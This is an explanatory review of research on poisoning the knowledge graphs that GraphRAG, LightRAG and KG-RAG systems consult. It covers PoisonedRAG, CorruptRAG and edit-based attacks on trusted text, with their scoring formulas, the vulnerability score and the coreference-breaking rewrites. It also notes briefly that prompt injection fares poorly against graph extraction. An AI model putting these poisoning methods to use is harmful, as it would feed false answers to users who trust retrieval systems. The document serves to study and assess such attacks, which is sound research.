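# Poisoning the knowledge graphs that language models consult

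## How language models build and read knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts by representing entities (people, companies, places or anything else with a name) as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. In symbols, a graph is G = (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R is the set of relations, and T, the set of facts, is a subset of E × R × E. Public graphs can be very large. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that Freebase, which takes some of its data from users' wiki contributions, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types.

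A toy graph is easier to follow. Take three invented facts about a company:

- (Marlow Labs, owned by, Tarn Group)
- (Tarn Group, based in, Oslo)
- (Tarn Group, led by, I. Berg)

"In which city is the owner of Marlow Labs based?" is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires following two or more relations in sequence. The chain runs from Marlow Labs to its owner, Tarn Group, and then to Oslo. Removing the entities from this chain leaves a relation path, "owned by, then based in". A second question, "Who leads the owner of Marlow Labs?", starts with the same step but ends differently. The link from Marlow Labs to Tarn Group is therefore a shared relation, meaning one used to answer several different questions. If someone gets a system to accept that a made-up company, Quill Holdings, owns Marlow Labs, both answers will be wrong.

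Language models use knowledge graphs through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches material from an outside source and gives it to the model along with the question. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) calls the ordinary form vector RAG. Software turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and returns the passages closest to the question. This works badly when the answer depends on connecting two documents. Suppose one document reports that Tarn Group bought Marlow Labs, and another, about office rents in Oslo, mentions Tarn Group's headquarters. If a user asks where the company that bought Marlow Labs has its headquarters, the search may miss the document with the answer because the question resembles the first document far more than the second.

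A graph stores the link between the two documents explicitly. In GraphRAG, a language model first turns a body of text into a knowledge graph, and the system draws its answers from that graph. KG-RAG uses a graph that already exists, such as Freebase or Wikidata. Many people call both kinds GraphRAG, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RAG Safety*. The difference matters for poisoning because an attacker gets into each kind in a different way.

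### From text to graph

The reference design is Microsoft GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues released as open-source software. It starts by cutting documents into chunks. Longer chunks cost less to process because they require fewer calls to the language model, but the model tends to miss details from early in the chunk. Microsoft's documentation page *Indexing Dataflow* gives a default chunk size of 300 tokens (units of text, roughly word fragments) and reports good experience with 1,200 when the model makes a second pass over each chunk.

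A language model then reads each chunk and lists its entities, each with a name, type and short description, and the relations between them, each with a source, target and description. From a sentence about Tarn Group completing its purchase of Marlow Labs, it would extract the two companies as entities and a relation with a description such as "Tarn Group owns Marlow Labs". The edge stores that sentence instead of a fixed label such as "owned by". Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, describe this all-text form as a departure from traditional knowledge graphs. As Edge and colleagues acknowledge, the model infers some relations that the text does not state explicitly, so the graph holds the model's paraphrase of its sources.

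The software then merges duplicates, because the same company may turn up in forty chunks but should have only one node. According to Microsoft, entities with the same name and type become one entity, relations with the same source and target become one relation, and the language model condenses each set of descriptions into a single text that should keep all the distinct information. In the version that Edge and colleagues tested, the number of duplicates of a relation became its weight. Names had to match exactly, so "Marlow Laboratories" would get its own node. Edge and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since duplicates usually end up in the same cluster later.

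A false claim that Quill Holdings owns Marlow Labs has a different target from the true claim, so the merging rule keeps the two as separate ownership edges instead of overwriting the true relation or blending them. The single description of the Marlow Labs node, however, may now mention both owners.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe merging somewhat differently. In their account, pronouns and other referring expressions determine whether mentions in different chunks become one entity. Microsoft's pipeline merges entities by comparing names, so these expressions can only have an effect one step earlier, when the model reads "the company" or "it" in a chunk and has to choose which name to record. The practical effect may be much the same, since a wrong or vague name there produces a separate node.

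Once the graph is assembled, the Leiden algorithm (a standard method for finding densely linked clusters) divides it into communities, then keeps dividing those until none splits further or they reach a set size. At each level, every entity belongs to exactly one community. The language model then writes a summary of each community. A whole community may not fit in the model's input, so the software adds material in a fixed order, starting with the relations whose two entities have the highest combined degree (the number of relations attached to each entity). For each relation, it adds the descriptions of both entities and of the relation itself, until it reaches the token limit. When a larger community does not fit, the software substitutes summaries of its sub-communities. The facts in the summaries are therefore selected by how connected their entities are, before anyone asks a question.

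Wen and colleagues write this process as a few functions. Each chunk cᵢ yields a small graph Gᵢ = f_extract(cᵢ), and the union G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₘ is the merged graph. A second function, f_community, partitions the merged graph into communities C₁, …, Cₖ, and each Cⱼ receives a summary Sⱼ. The communities and summaries are therefore computed from what the language model extracted, and the model does not later check them against the documents.

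### Local search and the ranking rule

Microsoft GraphRAG answers questions in two main ways. Global search is for broad questions about a whole collection. The model drafts partial answers from batches of community summaries, scores each from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, discards those that score zero and combines the best. Local search is for questions about particular entities, which includes most multi-hop questions. The original paper does not cover local search, as a code walk-through on Bertelsmann's technology blog notes, so the details come from the software and its documentation.

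According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, the method first finds the entities whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the question and uses them as access points to the graph. The second part of the Bertelsmann walk-through sets the number of entities to ten, though the code requests twice as many in case some have invalid identifiers. The software then collects every relation that touches a selected entity, every community that contains one and every chunk that mentions one. This is usually too much for the model to read, so the software ranks the results.

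Relations with both ends among the selected entities come first, ordered by the combined degree of the two ends. Relations with only one end among the selected entities come next. Liang and colleagues order this second group by degree too, whereas the code in the Bertelsmann walk-through orders it by how many links the outside entity has to selected entities and uses combined degree to break ties.

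The Marlow Labs graph shows how the parts interact. Let forty other companies also have their base in Oslo, which gives Oslo a degree of 41, and let an attacker add the false relation to Quill Holdings. Suppose the search selects Marlow Labs and Tarn Group. Their ownership relation then comes first, with a combined degree of only 5, ahead of the relation between Tarn Group and Oslo with 44, because both of its ends are in the selection. Quill Holdings, outside the selection and with a single link, comes last of all with 3. If its description resembles the question closely enough for the search to select it, the false relation moves up into the first group, still behind the true one. But three more invented facts about Quill Holdings raise its combined degree to 6, and the order flips. (In a graph this small everything would fit anyway. Ranking bites when the space runs out.)

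The space is 12,000 tokens by default. Community summaries get 10 per cent of it, and the software includes each summary whole or leaves it out. Entities and relations share 40 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent goes to chunks of the original text, so a poisoned document can reach the model both as a relation and as the passage that relation came from.

Descriptions also differ on how the software ranks the summaries. Liang and colleagues say it ranks a community by how many selected entities it contains. According to the Bertelsmann account, it ranks a community by the number of distinct chunks in which those entities appear, using an importance score from the language model to break ties. Under the second rule, repeating a name across many short documents would be enough to raise its community's rank, even without new entities.

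### LightRAG

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents the system of the same name as a cheaper and faster design. LightRAG also has a language model extract entities and relations from chunks and merge duplicates. *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025), which compares the two systems, notes that LightRAG then saves the graph without generating communities. Instead, each entity and relation gets a paragraph of text and at least one searchable key. An entity's key is its name, while a relation can have several keys, including broad themes.

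The model extracts two lists of keywords from each question, one specific and one general. For the Marlow Labs question, the specific list might contain "Marlow Labs", and the general list "corporate ownership" and "headquarters". LightRAG matches the specific keywords to entities and the general ones to relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it found. The search can therefore retrieve a false relation because its wording matches a general keyword, even if it has not already found either of the entities the relation connects.

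In *Under the Covers With LightRAG*, Lee reads the code as sorting relations first by the summed degree of both ends and then by weight, which is the extracting model's estimate of the relation's strength. His account does not put relations with both ends selected in a separate first group. It describes an earlier version of the software, and the HKUDS *LightRAG* repository was still gaining features in mid-2026, so the exact order may have changed.

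LightRAG also handles updates differently. It processes a new document in the usual way and adds the resulting nodes and edges to the existing graph. Systems that cluster entities into communities need a full rebuild, according to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). An attacker who slips a document into LightRAG's source would not have to wait for a full rebuild.

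### Reading a graph that already exists

Zhao and colleagues describe KG-RAG in two stages. A retriever picks a small part G_q of the graph G that is relevant to the question q, and a language model answers using q and G_q. KG-RAG has no extraction step. The facts are triples with fixed labels, with no descriptions and usually no source passage. KG-RAG methods differ mainly in how they choose G_q.

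Path retrieval looks for chains. For the question about the owner's city, a language model trained on the graph's vocabulary proposes relation paths such as "owned by, then based in". The software then starts at Marlow Labs, the entity named in the question, and follows those labels to find matching chains in the graph, a step called grounding. RoG works this way. GCR reverses the order by first listing all chains up to a set length from the starting entity and storing them in a tree. It then restricts the model's output to chains in that tree. Both methods keep the model from inventing paths by having it reason over ones that exist in the graph, but neither protects against false triples that are already there.

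Subgraph retrieval looks for a relevant neighbourhood of the graph. G-retriever compares embeddings of the question with those of entities and relations, then joins the closest matches into a connected subgraph, penalising each edge to keep the subgraph small. SubgraphRAG scores triples one at a time, using a small neural network to estimate the probability that a triple belongs in the answer's context from the question, the triple and a measure of the triple's distance from the entities in the question. It passes the highest-scoring triples to the language model as text. A triple can be retrieved even if no complete chain exists, but it must look relevant and, in SubgraphRAG, lie at a suitable distance from the question's entities.

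### Three ways in

Poisoning here means changing the outside source, but not the language model itself, so that the system later gives wrong answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the attack succeeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the answer the attacker chose. Liang and colleagues define the untargeted rate as the number of questions in a set X whose response ŷ differs from the true answer y, divided by |X|. As written, this formula also counts questions the system would have got wrong without the attack. Zhao and colleagues assign each question specific false answers partly to separate errors caused by the attack from the system's own mistakes.

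The first way to poison the graph is to add text. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add documents to the collection but change nothing else. PoisonedRAG, an attack built for ordinary RAG, also works by adding text. The added text enters the pipeline at chunking and extraction. It must then survive the model's paraphrase, rank high enough to be retrieved, and compete with the true statements, all of which remain. It can bypass extraction only through the half of the context reserved for original passages.

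Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who adds no documents but changes a few words in sources that people already trust, such as Wikipedia pages. The edits also enter at extraction, but they can remove relations as well as insert them. If the only sentence naming Tarn Group as the owner of Marlow Labs is changed to name another owner, the graph will contain only the false relation. Edits can also affect the merge without stating anything false, by making it unclear which company a sentence is about.

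The third route, writing triples, applies to KG-RAG. The attacker inserts facts directly into the stored graph, so no language model can drop or reword them before retrieval. Zhao and colleagues consider this realistic because users can edit graphs such as Wikidata, where adding a fact takes fewer permissions than deleting one. Their attacker can therefore only insert triples, must build them from entities and relations already in the graph, and has a small budget of K insertions per question. A false triple inserted this way is called a perturbation triple. Every route leaves a relation-level artifact in the graph, which is a false or altered relation that affects every question that uses it.

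Attacks on knowledge graphs are older than any of these systems. Before language models read graphs as text, much of the software that reasoned over graphs first trained a numerical model that gave each entity and relation a vector. TransE, an early method, learns vectors such that **h** + **r** ≈ **t** for a true triple (h, r, t). Zhang and colleagues showed in 2019 how to lower the plausibility score f that such a model gives a chosen fact. Their attacker, who knows the training facts and the learned vectors, finds the direction in which moving the head entity's vector lowers f fastest, ε* = −ε · ∂f/∂**h**, then ranks possible additions and deletions by how far retraining would push the vector that way, and makes the best M changes. They targeted entities because each relation type appears in so many facts that a few changes hardly move its vector. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge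 Graphs* (2021) and *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to systems that answer complex logical queries. The attacker in the 2023 paper knew only part of the graph and the type of embedding, trained a stand-in model on that part, and still steered a medical system to a chosen treatment in over 97 per cent of the targeted queries. All these attacks use poisoned facts to shift the vectors of a trained numerical model. Against GraphRAG, as Liang and colleagues point out, an attacker without access to the graph has to guess its structure from the questions and then write prose that a language model will index, retrieve and rely on.

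## The case that the graph layer resists poisoning

In ordinary RAG, a poisoned passage that the search returns reaches the language model exactly as the attacker wrote it. In GraphRAG, it must first get through extraction, merging and ranking, which may weaken poison written for ordinary RAG. Two research teams have found that attacks that nearly always work on ordinary RAG work less often on GraphRAG.

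### The attack they started from

Both teams used an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues introduced in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker picks M target questions Q₁, …, Q_M and a false answer Rᵢ for each, and can add N passages per question to the collection D, but cannot read the collection or query the language model. Write Γ for the added passages and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the search returns. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises

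(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the targeted attack success rate.

Solving this directly is impractical, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each passage. The search must return the passage, and the model must give the false answer when it reads that passage alone. A passage can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a copy of the question is very easy to find but asserts nothing. They therefore build each passage from two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the search to return the passage and I gets the model to give the false answer.

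A language model writes I, about 30 words that support the false answer. The attacker then asks a model the question with I as its only context. If the model does not give the false answer, the attacker has I rewritten. Two or three tries were usually enough. An attacker who knows nothing about the search software uses the question as S, because no other text resembles the question more closely. An attacker who knows the embedding model can instead look for the S′ that maximises Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)), the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage. On Natural Questions, one of the three question sets, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time when PaLM 2 gave the answers, whether or not the attacker knew the embedding model.

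The attack achieved that 97 per cent by adding five passages per question to a collection of 2.7 million genuine texts. The simpler version of the attack reached 99 per cent on HotpotQA and 91 per cent on MS-MARCO, which both have larger collections. Without an attack, the system answered 70 per cent of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80 per cent on HotpotQA and 83 per cent on MS-MARCO. When the passages on Natural Questions contained only the question, the attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time, and when they contained only the false statement, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time.

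The search returned five passages and the attacker had added five, so poisoned passages could fill the whole context. They made up 96 per cent of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions and all of them on HotpotQA.

### The same attack on a graph

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions each, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and five short passages per question. On MuSiQue, a public question set, the attack's success rate was 88.4 per cent against ordinary RAG and 57.6 per cent against Microsoft GraphRAG. On questions about cyber-security, it fell from 97.4 to 68.4 per cent.

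Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the second measurement in *KEPo*, a paper mainly about a new attack designed for graphs. They used MuSiQue and two parts of a benchmark called GraphRAG-Bench, one built on little-known pre-twentieth-century fiction and the other on clinical guidelines for cancer. They replaced Microsoft GraphRAG with nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version that costs less to run, and added LightRAG and HippoRAG 2, a graph system designed as a long-term memory for language models. GPT-4o judged whether each response supported the attacker's answer. The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rates in per cent.

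| System | Fiction | Medical | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 82.9 | 72.2 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 51.5 | 15.2 | 53.6 | 40.1 |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 15.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 36.8 | 14.8 | 47.6 | 33.1 |
| LightRAG, global search | 28.8 | 13.4 | 39.5 | 27.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 57.7 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 45.6 |

All fifteen attack success rates on graph systems are lower than the rate for ordinary RAG on the same questions. On MuSiQue, the only question set both papers used, local search cut attack success by 30.6 points, compared with 30.8 in Liang and colleagues' tests. Some of that closeness may be luck, because the teams used different software and scoring rules, but the effect is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one laboratory. Questions that the graph systems would have got wrong anyway don't explain it either.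 When Chen and colleagues counted only questions that a system had answered correctly before the attack, average success still fell from 78.3 per cent on ordinary RAG to 31.5 per cent on local search. Even two attacks built for graphs, Chen and colleagues' own and Liang and colleagues' GragPoison, had higher average success on ordinary RAG than on any of the graph systems.

Global search was the hardest target. Chen and colleagues explain that it ranks whole communities by how relevant their summaries are to the question, and a few short passages can hardly dominate the summary of a large community. However, the 10.7 per cent figure comes from Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of the software that reads only the highest-ranked communities. Microsoft's version works through all of them in batches, so it would at least read a poisoned community. Chen and colleagues consider the two versions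 to perform about equally well on collections as small as those used in research.

The same team also tried two older kinds of attack on GraphRAG-Bench, word substitution and prompt injection (hiding instructions to the model in a document). Both did poorly against GraphRAG, and the success of RAG poisoning fell by up to 80 per cent. The team says word substitution fails because it exploits quirks in how smaller language models process synonyms, while GraphRAG uses large models that understand the altered sentence anyway. This explanation has little to do with graphs, so an ordinary RAG system built on equally large models should gain as much. It also doesn't cover edits that change what a sentence asserts. The team's example only changes New York's location from "in the United States" to "in North America", which is still true.

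According to the paper, prompt injection fails because a bare instruction names no entities or relations, so extraction has nothing to put in the graph. That reasoning is sound for an instruction standing alone, but weaker for one that shares a chunk with ordinary facts, because Microsoft's local search also gives the model original chunks. For the same reason, the paper's claim that building a graph keeps injected text from going directly to the model is too strong. The claim fits global search, where the model reads summaries.

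*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, reports that targeted poisoning becomes less effective under GraphRAG and attributes this to the graph index and the different retrieval pipeline. It repeats an earlier finding, so it isn't additional evidence for the two measurements.

### Why the passages lose force

Liang and colleagues propose three causes, which act at different points in the pipeline.

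The earliest protection comes at extraction, when a language model that reads a false claim about something it knows may leave the claim out or write down the true fact instead. Chen and colleagues likewise expect models to correct themselves on factual questions where they already have knowledge. The protection is limited by that knowledge. A model that has no information about Marlow Labs has no basis for rejecting a claim that Quill Holdings owns it, and companies often build these systems for documents that no model has seen.

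In the table, local search cut attack success by 31.4 points on the fiction set and 30.6 on MuSiQue. The fiction set favours obscure books to avoid text the models were trained on, while MuSiQue draws on Wikipedia, which their training data covers well. If models resisted the poison mainly by correcting it from memory, the graph should have protected MuSiQue much better. The two sets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't rule out that explanation, but it does suggest that something else accounts for much of the protection.

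Competition from accurate text may be a better explanation. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the poisoned passages crowded out nearly everything else. In GraphRAG, a search that lands on Marlow Labs can retrieve both the true owner and the false one, so the model has to choose between them, and the true claim usually has more text supporting it. This would also explain the medical results, where the fall was steepest. One of those questions asks for the main methods of diagnosing and monitoring rectal cancer, which clinical guidelines cover at length. A few short passages naming other methods would have to compete with a lot of text that contradicts them.

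If this is the main cause, the graph itself may explain only part of the resistance, because an ordinary RAG system that returned thirty passages instead of five would also put true text beside false. Chen and colleagues do not report a test of PoisonedRAG against ordinary RAG with the same 12,000 tokens of context that Microsoft's local search gets. Such a test would show how much of the gap remains.

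The last cause is ranking. A made-up entity such as Quill Holdings has few relations, so it ranks near the bottom, where the token limit may cut it off. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about communities. A PoisonedRAG passage has two parts. The part that gets it retrieved is just a question and contains no complete triple. The other part makes a shallow claim with few ties to the rest of the graph, so the passage produces a small, isolated community with a low rank.

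The loss of the question can't be the whole story, to judge by HotpotQA. The false statement needed no question in front of it there to succeed every time on ordinary RAG, yet Chen and colleagues measured only 55.3 per cent for the full attack with LightRAG's local search and 45.6 per cent with its global search. (The models and the scoring differ between the two papers, so the size of this gap means little.)

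An attacker can also avoid the weakness of low degree by choosing a false answer that is already well connected. In the toy graph, Oslo has a degree of 41. If sixty other companies were based in Bergen, a false relation placing Tarn Group there would create no new entity. It would raise Tarn Group's degree to 4 and Bergen's to 61, for a combined 65, against 45 for the true relation with Oslo. Ranking by combined degree favours well-connected entities whether or not the relation between them is true, so if the search had selected Tarn Group but neither city, the false relation would rank first.

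All three causes are plausible, but Liang and colleagues argue for them mostly from worked examples. Nobody has disabled the causes one at a time to test them. A fairly easy first step would be to count how many of the false relations are in the graph after indexing. This would show how many are lost in extraction rather than in ranking. Chen and colleagues measured how high poisoned material ranks in LightRAG's results, but only for their own attack.

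### How much protection is left

Switching from ordinary RAG to GraphRAG reduces exposure to PoisonedRAG by about a third, but the attack still succeeds on more than half of the targeted questions. On Microsoft GraphRAG, it succeeded on 57.6 per cent of the MuSiQue questions and 68.4 per cent of the cyber-security questions, using passages that were not designed to target graphs.

The size of the drop also depends on the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which also targets ordinary RAG but allows the attacker only one passage per question. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 54.1 per cent with local search on nano-GraphRAG, against 40.1 per cent for PoisonedRAG, which uses five passages. A likely reason is that an attacker with only one passage must write it to override the genuine text around it, so that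 text is much less of an obstacle.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Chen and colleagues rebuilt CorruptRAG from its published description and lengthened its passages to 100 words to suit the longer questions in GraphRAG-Bench, but they mention no such change for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG's success rate also fell to 34.2 per cent on the medical questions with local search and to 10.8 per cent on MuSiQue with global search. But on MuSiQue with local search it was 79.7 per cent, less than four points below the 83.4 per cent it reached on ordinary RAG. That result doesn't fit the abstract's description of attacks designed for conventional RAG as "ineffective against GraphRAG".

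## Changing a few words of trusted text

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both add passages, so their false claims have to compete with the true ones. An attacker who edits existing text can instead overwrite the true claim. Wen and colleagues designed two attacks that only edit existing text. The targeted attack rewrites a few passages to control the answer to a chosen question, and the universal attack changes scattered words so that the system gets more questions wrong overall.

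### From the graph back to the text

In the targeted attack, a language model first picks an entity from the question to serve as the target entity. The attacker then gives every community that contains this entity a vulnerability score,

V = (1 + Dₑ)(1 + Cₑ) / log(1 + TLen).

Here Dₑ is the target entity's degree within the community, and TLen is the length of the community summary. Cₑ is the entity's betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other entities run through it. The attacker picks the community with the highest score, reasoning that a well-connected entity influences more of the summary and a short summary takes less editing to change.

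In the toy graph, Tarn Group might belong to a small community with Marlow Labs, Oslo and I. Berg. Its degree there is 3, and its betweenness is 1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) because every route between the other three passes through it. With a 200-word summary and natural logarithms, V = (4 × 2) / log 201 ≈ 1.5. A larger community might add the forty other companies based in Oslo. Tarn Group's degree would still be 3, but its betweenness would drop to about 0.09 because most routes would run through Oslo and bypass it. With an 800-word summary, V is about 0.65, so the attacker picks the small community. Microsoft GraphRAG puts each entity in exactly one community per level, so the score only determines how far down the hierarchy the attacker goes.

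Wen and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim's graph, so the attacker would have to get these numbers from a copy built from the same text, and that copy may have different communities. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, argue that Leiden clustering is not reproducible on sparse graphs. Moving an entity with only one or two relations between clusters hardly affects the score that Leiden tries to maximise, so a huge number of divisions score almost equally well, and changing even one edge can alter which scores best. The graphs in Wen and colleagues' tests were sparse. One had 347 entities and 379 relations, an average degree of about 2.2.

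The attack may survive this, because the next step keeps only the target entity, its immediate neighbours and the relations among them. These depend much less on where the boundary of a community falls. Every chunk of text linked to this neighbourhood becomes a candidate for rewriting, and the attacker ranks the candidates by

C = w₁·S_graph + w₂·S_semantic + w₃·S_attitude.

S_graph is the PageRank of the chunk's entity within the neighbourhood. An entity has a high PageRank if other entities with high PageRank link to it. S_semantic is the similarity between the embeddings of the chunk and the question, and S_attitude is a language model's rating of how emotional the chunk's tone is. The attacker scales each term from 0 to 1 across the candidates, and the weights are normally 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

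For the question of which city Marlow Labs' owner is based in, a chunk about Tarn Group's head office might score 1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three terms, which gives C = 0.76. An angry column about office rents, linked to Oslo, which is less central in the graph, might score 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives C = 0.35. GPT-4o then rewrites the top-ranked chunks, changing facts or tone but keeping the style. The changes take effect when the system next builds its graph.

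### Nine in ten targeted questions

Wen and colleagues tested the targeted attack on Microsoft GraphRAG, one document at a time. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 multi-hop questions per document, people checked them, and a language model judged whether the attack had produced the intended answer. The attack succeeded on 93.1 per cent of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5 per cent about the Wikipedia article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and 91.2 per cent about the article on Japan's asset price bubble. On the same documents, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 69 to 72 per cent, and a crude alternative that inserted emotionally charged words without regard for sense succeeded on 14 to 18 per cent.

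Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk gave a success rate of 55.8 per cent, rewriting two gave 81.3 per cent and rewriting three gave 91.2 per cent, after which the rate levelled off. One would expect this if a single document states most facts only two or three times, because three rewrites would then remove nearly every true copy. Wen and colleagues did not test a larger collection such as a company's archive, which might state the owner of Marlow Labs in forty documents, so that three rewrites would leave thirty-seven of them intact.

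They also did not compare their way of choosing chunks with a simpler one that needs no graph, such as searching the document for the sentences that answer the question and changing those. The same edits would presumably mislead ordinary RAG too, because it would retrieve the false sentence and nothing would contradict it. Without either comparison, the success rates are good evidence that editing a source works, but not that graphs make it work better.

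The tests of the ranking formula leave the same doubt. The attack succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time with equal weights and 91.2 per cent with extra weight on graph structure, a difference of about one question even if the figures cover all three documents. Wen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that giving graph structure more weight works better. Using one term alone was clearly worse, at 65.3 per cent for graph structure, 58.2 per cent for similarity to the question and 51.7 per cent for tone. Yet tone has little to do with whether a chunk contains the answer, and ranking by it alone still worked about half the time. Once the attacker has narrowed the text to the target's neighbourhood, picking chunks at random might work nearly as well.

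The 48 changed words the paper highlights are only the minimum for *The Little Prince*. The average was 155 words there, 325 for the financial crisis and 334 for the Japanese bubble. PoisonedRAG's five passages per question probably add up to a similar amount of text.

No whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 questions gives the reported success rates of 89.5 and 91.2 per cent, though 27 out of 29 would give the reported 93.1 per cent. The two rates may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention more than one run.

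### Breaking the links between mentions

The universal attack targets coreference, which is when different expressions refer to the same thing. Take this passage from the invented archive:

"Tarn Group bought Marlow Labs last spring. The group has its head office in Oslo, and I. Berg has led it since 2019."

"Tarn Group", "the group", "its" and "it" form a coreference chain, meaning they all refer to the same company. When a language model extracts the relations, it has to follow this chain to connect Oslo and Berg to Tarn Group.

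If an attacker changes "the group" to "the business", the passage still reads well and is still true, but the second sentence could describe either company. The model might still attach Oslo and Berg to Tarn Group, and then the edit has no effect. It might instead attach them to Marlow Labs, create a separate entity called "the business", or leave the vague sentence out, in which case Berg would be missing from the graph if no other passage mentioned him. In the last three cases, the graph no longer has the chain needed to answer "Who leads the owner of Marlow Labs?"

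Changing the form of a name can do the same damage. If one passage calls the company "Tarn" and the model copies that name, Microsoft GraphRAG will create a separate node for "Tarn" because it matches names exactly. Some of the company's relations will then be attached to that node instead. The universal attack is meant to preserve each sentence's meaning, unlike LogicPoison, which also edits text but swaps entities.

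The attacker doesn't need to see the graph. GPT-4o finds the coreference chains in each chunk and proposes several small rewrites that weaken them. Each rewrite gets an impact score,

I = α·S_entity + β·S_relation + γ·(1 − S_vec).

To calculate the score, GPT-4o extracts entities and relations from both the original chunk and the rewrite. S_entity measures the symmetric difference between the two entity sets, meaning the entities that appear in only one version. S_relation does the same for relations. S_vec is the similarity between the embeddings of the two versions. The weights α, β and γ are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The rewrite with the highest score replaces the original chunk.

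Wen and colleagues say this score favours rewrites that stay close in meaning to the original, but the formula as printed has the opposite effect. The term 1 − S_vec, which carries half the weight, grows as the two versions become less alike. Separate constraints counteract this by requiring each rewrite to read fluently, preserve the local meaning of the text and stay within a small edit distance of the original. The printed formula may be a misprint, but the paper also describes the large γ as a way to prioritise semantic preservation, so it isn't clear which formula the experiments used.

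The other problem is that two calls to a language model may return somewhat different lists of entities even if a rewrite has no effect, and the score counts any such difference as impact. An attacker who picks the highest-scoring of several rewrites may therefore get one that happened to produce an unusual extraction, and its apparent effect could disappear when the victim's system processes the same text.

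### Accuracy falls by half

Wen and colleagues report that the universal attack reduced accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 per cent on LightRAG. They used *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, but they give only one accuracy figure per system and do not say which document it is for. Replacing words with synonyms and ignoring coreference reduced accuracy to 85 per cent on both systems. The universal attack achieved its full effect with an edit distance of no more than three. Larger edits made the text less predictable to a language model but did not reduce accuracy further. The detectors the researchers tried caught few of the edits.

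All of these accuracy figures are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 questions. If there were 20, Microsoft GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10. The usual 95 per cent interval is about 76 to 99 per cent for 19 correct answers and about 30 to 70 per cent for 10, so even with this small sample, the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence. Equal weights in the impact score reduced accuracy to 55 per cent instead of 50, a difference of one question. Using only one of the three terms left accuracy at 70 to 75 per cent.

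The paper reports 60 changed words out of 134,072 in the war article and 32 out of 94,496 in *The Little Prince*, but these totals may count characters instead of words. *The Little Prince* has roughly 17,000 words in English, and 94,496 looks more like its length in characters. The attack also chooses a rewrite for every chunk. At 1,200 tokens per chunk, 134,072 words would make about 150 chunks, far more than the 60 changed words, whereas 134,072 characters would make fewer than 30. If the totals are in characters, the attack changed roughly one word in 370 in the war article and one in 530 in the book, instead of one in 2,200 and one in 3,000. The edits would still be small, but the claim that they affect less than 0.05 per cent of the text would be wrong by a factor of five or six.

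In Wen and colleagues' description of GraphRAG, the model answers only from community summaries, so it can't use facts lost from the graph. Microsoft's local search reserves half its context space for source passages. If a passage is still true after the edit, a capable model might find the answer there even when the graph has lost it. For the same reason, the universal attack would probably do little to ordinary RAG, which never builds the links that the attack breaks. If so, this would be a clear case of a graph making poisoning worse, but the paper reports no test on ordinary RAG.

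### How much of the graph survived

Wen and colleagues support their explanation of the lost accuracy by comparing the graphs before and after the attack. Their main measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Microsoft GraphRAG produced 347 nodes from the original war article and 327 from the edited version. The paper reports that 56.5 per cent of the original nodes, or 196, survived, so 151 disappeared and 131 new ones appeared. The two graphs together contain 347 + 327 − 196 = 478 different nodes, so the overlap is 196 / 478 = 0.41. The same calculation works for the other graphs in the paper.

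| System and document | Nodes before / after | Nodes kept | Node overlap | Relations before / after | Relations kept | Relation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347 / 327 | 196 | 0.41 | 379 / 390 | 105 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 / 97 | 60 | 0.43 | 119 / 121 | 42 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436 / 405 | 189 | 0.29 | 388 / 378 | 56 | 0.08 |
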